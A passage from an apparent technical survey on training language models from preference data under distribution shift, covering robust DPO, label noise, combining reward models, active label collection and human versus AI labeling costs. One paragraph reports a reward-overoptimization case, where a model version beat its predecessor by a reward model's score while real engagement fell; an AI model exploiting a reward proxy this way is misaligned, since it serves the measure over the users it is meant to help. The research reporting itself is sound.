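| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Max-min | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |

The max-min policy raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the first row without lowering the majority's. But its training data apparently had groups of equal size, so the second row is the fairer comparison. Against that row, the second group's win rate rose by 2 to 8 points, measured on only 50 prompts. Simply balancing the data achieved much of the improvement. The experiments also don't show whether the clustering step would find a minority one tenth the size of the majority.

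The majority shows no visible loss partly because the test compares the new model with the original. Both groups can prefer the new model even if a model trained for one group alone would have suited that group better. *MPO* (2025) points to two practical problems, unstable training and the heavy computation needed to run reinforcement learning with several reward models.

### When a high loss means a bad label

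Labeling mistakes tend to have high losses, so DRO can amplify them. Suppose many judges compare the same pair, and five in six choose the better response. A model that matches this split has a loss of 0.18 on the majority's judgments and 1.79 on the rest. With $\tau = 1$, each minority judgment gets five times the weight, so the weighted data are split evenly. Training with KL-based DRO lowers the model's final probability for the better response from 83% to about 69%, or to about 54% with $\tau = 0.1$. The better response still ranks first, so evenly spread mistakes mostly make the model less confident. Mistakes concentrated in one kind of comparison are more harmful, because training then focuses on that kind.

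Zhu and colleagues recognize this problem, and their classifier factor is meant to reduce the influence of outliers and mislabeled examples. But their method, DoRA, didn't clearly beat Robust DPO, which is designed to correct for randomly flipped labels. In their test on the original HH-RLHF pairs, Robust DPO won 77.8% of comparisons with Mistral and 74.2% with Llama, while DoRA won 75.4% with both.

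Jian and Yang treat uncertain labels separately from other shifts. Their method, TPO, assumes that up to a share $\rho_S$ of judgments could be reversed, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss when the preferred response is ahead:

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \rho_S\,\max(m,0)$$

where $m$ is the preferred response's lead. Ordinary DPO always gains from a larger lead, but this loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\rho_S}{\rho_S}$, or about 2.9 if $\rho_S$ is 5%. When Jian and Yang deliberately reversed some training labels, TPO generally did better than DPO. It beat every alternative when they reversed many of the most clear-cut judgments, while Robust DPO was best against random reversals.

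No such correction helps when the labels are consistently wrong for the target. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematic label errors among the limits of robust DPO.

### Whether the set contains the target

A robust model's guarantee covers only the distributions in the set it was trained against. In the length example, the share of open-ended prompts falls from 90% to 10%, a total variation distance of 0.8. The set would need a radius of at least 0.8 to include this shift, and at 0.8 Mandal and colleagues' reward model was 18 points worse than with ordinary training.

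Like importance weights, a KL set of any size can't cover prompts that the source lacks. A Wasserstein set can include new text, but only text that is close under the chosen distance measure. Adding "not" to a sentence may barely move its embedding while reversing its meaning. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* notes more generally that the distance measure may not match what people consider similar, and that the set's shape matters as well as its radius.

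The proof of the approximation behind Wasserstein DPO requires the radius to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. A shrinking radius suits sampling error, which also shrinks as $n$ grows, but not a fixed difference between source and target.

Xu and colleagues' guarantees assume that every distribution in the set has good coverage, an assumption they call moderately restrictive. Even then, their bound on the error in the robust policy's parameters shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap.

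### Choosing the radius

The best radius in Mandal and colleagues' experiments was 0.2 for the reward model, 0.8 for DPO on HHH Alignment and 0.4 for DPO on MT-Bench. They attribute the reward model's decline at larger radii to requiring robustness to too many shifts at once. That explanation is reasonable, but a developer can't use it to choose a radius.

Researchers have mostly responded by making the set of possible targets more specific. Zhu and colleagues used $\tau = 1$ throughout, and found that DoRA generally did better than plain DRO across a range of values. Jian and Yang give TPO separate radii for the mix of groups, the prompts and the judgments, and leave the responses unchanged. With Qwen, TPO scored 87.0% on the source and 85.3% under the combined shift, better than DPO on both. But a developer has to choose all three radii. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of their trade-off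 parameter to future work.

Held-out source data can't show which radius to use for the uncertainty set in distributionally robust optimization (DRO), because a model trained for the worst case is expected to do worse on the source. Choosing the radius reliably requires some labeled comparisons from the target, which DRO is supposed to make unnecessary.

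## Combining reward models and collecting new labels

A developer who can pay for some judgments on the target task has to decide how to use them. The developer may also have reward models from related tasks, but nobody knows how well they work on the new one.

### Using imperfect reward models to find responses

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, propose Transfer Policy Optimization, which uses existing reward models to choose the responses that the target's judges compare. The judges still supply every label. (Jian and Yang's robust method, also called TPO, is unrelated.)

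Each source reward model has its own optimal policy, the one that would be best if that model's scores were correct. Such a policy is useful for collecting data if it writes the kinds of response that the true optimal policy $\pi^*$ would write. The *coverage coefficient* measures this:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

It is 1 when the policies match, and it grows as $\pi$ neglects responses that $\pi^*$ favors. Since $\pi^*$ is unknown, a developer can't calculate it, but the KL penalty links it to something easier to estimate. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty. Substituting the formula for the optimal policy gives

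$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

so a policy that does almost as well as $\pi^*$ must also be close to it. If all scores lie between 0 and $R$, the two policies' probabilities for a response differ by at most a factor of $e^{2R/\beta}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that

$$C(\pi) \;\le\; 1 + \kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)\,\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}{\beta}, \qquad \kappa(u) = \frac{(u-1)^2}{u-1-\log u}$$

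The source policy with the highest value therefore has the best guaranteed coverage. This guarantee fails without the penalty. If one response scores 1 and another scores 0.99, a policy that always gives the second loses only 0.01 in value, but its coverage coefficient is infinite because it never gives the best response.

The guarantee is informative only when the penalty is strong. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, a policy that falls short by 0.1 has a coefficient of at most 1.9. With $\beta = 0.05$, $\kappa$ is about $2\times10^{17}$, so the bound is useless as an estimate. The bound is more useful as a reason to prefer high-value sources.

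The algorithm works in blocks:

1. For part of each block, run an ordinary online method, which collects judgments on the learning policy's own responses.
2. For the rest, estimate the value of each source policy, and of a policy trained offline on all the judgments so far.
3. Pick the policy with the highest estimate, have it and the reference model each answer a new prompt, and buy a judgment.
4. After the last block, train the final policy on all the judgments.

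The estimates for the source policies are optimistic because they include a bonus that shrinks as the algorithm tries each policy. The estimate for the offline policy is pessimistic, so the algorithm chooses that policy only when it is clearly better. Including the offline policy keeps the source models' errors from limiting the algorithm.

The guarantee concerns *regret*, the total shortfall in value of the policies used to collect data. With $W$ source models, $T$ judgments and a shortfall of $\Delta$ for the best source, regret grows roughly as $W\sqrt{T}$ at first. Once $T$ is well beyond $W^2/\Delta^2$, it grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of judgments halves the average shortfall. With four sources and $\Delta = 0.1$, the switch to the slower growth would come at about 1,600 judgments, ignoring constants that can be very large. Early regret depends on the number of sources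 instead of the complexity of the whole class of policies.

### Win rates in place of values

Estimating values this way takes too much computation for a language model. The practical version estimates how often each source's responses beat those of the policy being trained. It picks the source with the highest estimated win rate, again with a bonus for sources it has rarely tried. If no source does well enough, the policy learns from its own responses.

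A very low win rate against a nearly optimal policy proves that a source has poor coverage. A high win rate doesn't prove good coverage, because a source can win often by moving far from the reference model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this gap between theory and practice but still favor high win rates.

They tested the method by training T5-small (80 million parameters) to summarize news articles from the XSum dataset. A reward model based on Llama-3-8B stood in for human judges. The four sources were two automatic measures of similarity to a human-written summary (ROUGE and BERTScore) and the probabilities that two larger T5 models assigned to a summary. In each of three rounds, the policy generated eight candidate summaries for each of 10,000 articles. Four were ordinary samples, and the other four were those the chosen source scored highest out of 32 samples. They then trained the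 policy with DPO on the best and worst of the eight, as ranked by the Llama-based reward model.

| Opponent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same training without source models | 52.1% | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Always using the worst source (ROUGE) | 53.1% | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Always using the best source (T5-large) | 49.5% | 49.1% | 50.6% |

These are the method's win rates, so 50% is a tie. The method did about as well as a developer who knew the best source in advance, and slightly better than one who ignored the sources. By the third round, it had mostly returned to learning from the policy's own samples. When two other training losses replaced DPO, its final win rates against training without sources were 55.3% and 52.2%.

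The gains are small, and the experiment compares performance after equal amounts of labeling, so it doesn't show how many labels the method saves. Two of the sources needed a human-written summary of every training article, which a developer with a new task may not have. Having T5-large choose among the policy's samples worked better than training on T5-large's own summaries. Huang and colleagues suspect that the small model was too unlikely to write the larger model's summaries, which is the same problem DPO has with unlikely responses.

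### When the sources supply the labels

A poor source in Transfer Policy Optimization wastes some judgments, but the target's judges can still correct for it. The problem is harder if the sources themselves provide the judgments, as when a developer combines crowdworkers, experts and AI judges who all differ from the target in some way. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyze this case in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*.

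In each of $K$ rounds, $M$ sources compare a response from the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy. Let $p_k^*$ be the probability that an ideal judge prefers the current policy's response in round $k$, and $p_k^m$ the probability that source $m$ does. The analysis limits each source's total mismatch:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|p_k^m - p_k^*\big| \;\le\; \omega$$

Regret here is the total shortfall in the chance of beating the reference policy. When the effect of each action is known, as it is when a language model adds a word to a text, the best achievable regret grows roughly as

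$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

Adding sources reduces the first term, sampling noise, but not the second, bias, so an extra source stops helping much once $\omega$ exceeds about $\sqrt{K/M}$.

That threshold is strict. With 10,000 rounds and four sources, $\sqrt{K/M}$ is 50, which allows an average mismatch of only half a percentage point per comparison, ignoring constants. If every source is off by 5 points on average, $\omega$ is 500, and bias outweighs noise even with a single source. If the shift in judgments is fixed, $\omega$ grows in proportion to $K$, so collecting more judgments doesn't reduce the average shortfall.

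This is a worst case. In the proof, one response is slightly better than another, but every source shows no preference between them, so no algorithm can identify the better one. Opposite biases in different sources could partly cancel out, but the analysis doesn't assume that they will.

Simply pooling the labels can do much more damage. In entirely theoretical work, Shi and colleagues construct an example in which a method that treats all labels as unbiased has regret of about $\omega\sqrt{K}$. With 10,000 rounds and $\omega = 50$, its regret is about 5,000, compared with about 100 for their algorithm with four sources. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where the reward model is still uncertain, because a biased label can distort its estimates most there. The algorithm doesn't identify which sources are biased, and its guarantee holds only if the mismatch is no larger than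 an upper limit on $\omega$ that the developer has to supply.

### Collecting new comparisons as the model changes

Anthropic kept collecting new judgments while developing its 2022 assistant, and Meta did much the same for Llama 2 in 2023. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says developers normally update their preference data and reward models repeatedly.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) developed 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing a version, they sampled conversations with it, had trained annotators rank responses by how engaging they were, retrained the reward model and used it to train the next version. In week-long tests with real users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement.

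The reward models went out of date quickly. The table shows their accuracy on successive batches of comparisons from stored conversations in 2024.

| Latest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
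| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model was right only 55% to 62% of the time on batches of preference data newer than its training data. Adding the new batch to the training data brought accuracy back to between 72% and 74%. For comparisons that annotators made while chatting live, accuracy on newer batches was 50% to 55%, close to random guessing.

The annotation guidelines hardly changed, so a new standard of judgment probably doesn't explain the drop, which is surprisingly large for a gap of about a month. Later data also barely improved accuracy on earlier batches. Each batch may have had its own quirks, such as a different mix of models writing the responses.

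In a conversation, the prompt includes everything the model has already said, so changing the policy also changes the prompts. Nie and colleagues trained one model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from conversations with older versions. The first model scored 10.6% higher on their measure of engagement among active users.

Collecting new comparisons doesn't prevent overoptimization between updates. Version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time according to one trained on internal conversations. Engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team has since tried to keep reward-model win rates below 65%.

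If a developer collects new responses but keeps the same prompts and judges, each round temporarily removes the response shift but leaves the prompt and judgment shifts. In the cooking example, hobbyists would compare the latest model's answers, but the data would still include no questions about cars and no judgments from food-safety inspectors. To remove all three shifts, the developer needs prompts from the target task, responses from the current policy and judgments from the people whose preferences define the target. Even Meta's process does not show whether users would, on reflection, want the more engaging response.

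### Which target labels to buy

Labels are most valuable where the target needs them and the source has few. The length example had 9,000 open-ended comparisons and 1,000 factual ones, for a target with 90% factual prompts. Suppose the developer can buy 1,000 more, and the reward model takes the prompt type as an input. By the formula from Ge and colleagues, the expected error is proportional to

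$$\frac{0.1}{n_{\text{open}}} + \frac{0.9}{n_{\text{factual}}}$$

Spending the whole budget on factual comparisons cuts this by about half. Buying 1,000 with the source's mix cuts it by only 9%.

Developers can also look for gaps by examining failures. Nie and colleagues found that their model often answered Hindi speakers in English, and that the reward model favored English responses to Hindi prompts. They collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and added training examples based on the failures. The failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%, though the new training examples may account for much of the drop.

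*Active selection* automates the search by choosing comparisons that should teach the reward model most. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind attached 100 small networks to a reward model and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 16 responses, and the method requested a judgment on the pair whose outcome the networks disagreed about most. For example, a model asked whether a text is positive or negative might answer "Positive" and "Positive sentiment". Comparing these teaches the reward model very little, while comparing "Positive" with "Neutral" shows which answer the judge prefers.

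With fewer than 20,000 judgments, Asghari and colleagues' method matched ordinary RLHF that used 200,000 judgments on the starting model's responses. They project a thousandfold saving at a million judgments, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. The tenfold saving reflects the combined effect of active selection and updating the policy after every 64 judgments. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the judge in both training and testing, and the prompts for both came from the same collection. The experiment therefore shows savings in keeping up with a changing policy, but it doesn't test whether they extend to a new task.

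Active selection has had less encouraging results with real people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested it on control tasks, not language models, and found that none of the active methods beat choosing comparisons at random when crowdworkers provided the labels. Methods designed for one consistent judge may lose their advantage when several people disagree.

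Researchers also differ on which pairs are best to label. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) favor pairs with a large predicted quality difference, and report matching or beating standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. Such pairs may suit DPO, which benefits from very good preferred responses, while uncertain pairs may be better for a reward model that has to make fine distinctions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that select both the conversation and the annotator.

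There is no general figure for how many target labels are enough. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number, but it depends on the difficulty of the problem. After pretraining on unlabeled summaries and training on only 5,000 labels, GRAM came within about 3 points of a model trained on 92,000.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

AI labels are far cheaper than human labels. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that it cost ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 to have GPT-3.5 label nine responses to a prompt, and ¥6.3 to have three people judge a single pair. At that rate, 10,000 human-labeled pairs would cost ¥63,000, or roughly $9,000. The basic AI labels were less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. Prices and models have since changed, but the difference in cost explains why developers try to save human judgments for where they matter most.

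Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, use human labels to direct a much larger amount of AI labeling:

1. People carefully label a set of comparisons, using search engines, code execution and AI assistants where necessary.
2. A reward model trained on AI-labeled data predicts these judgments, which exposes its mistakes.
3. For each mistake, the system retrieves up to eight similar comparisons from a pool of public data. It retrieves fewer when the reward model is right but unsure.
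4. Several language models label the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-labeled examples in their prompts.

After eight rounds and about a million comparisons, the process continued without people and produced 26 million curated pairs. Careful curation mattered more than the number of pairs. In an early version, a reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 290,000 pairs outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

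The researchers tested parts of the process during the first round. Filtering public data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. A separate test showed that the benefit depended on how people worked:

| What the annotators had | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
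| The same, with AI-written notes on the task and criteria | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

Quick human judgments were thus barely better than none. The three groups labeled different data, which could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, but not for the full protocol's lead. Many of the benchmark questions have checkable answers, so search and code execution would help less on a target task that is a matter of taste.

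It can also make sense to spend more per pair on test data than on training data. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair did as well as those trained only on unanimous pairs, with 71.0% and 70.9% accuracy on a unanimous test set. An untrained baseline scored 66.8%. On a test set with one judgment per pair, all of the models scored between 59% and 60%, so noise in the labels almost hid the benefit of training. A developer with a small budget could therefore buy one judgment per pair for training and several per pair for a small test set. However, requiring unanimity removes the pairs on which the target's judges really disagree.
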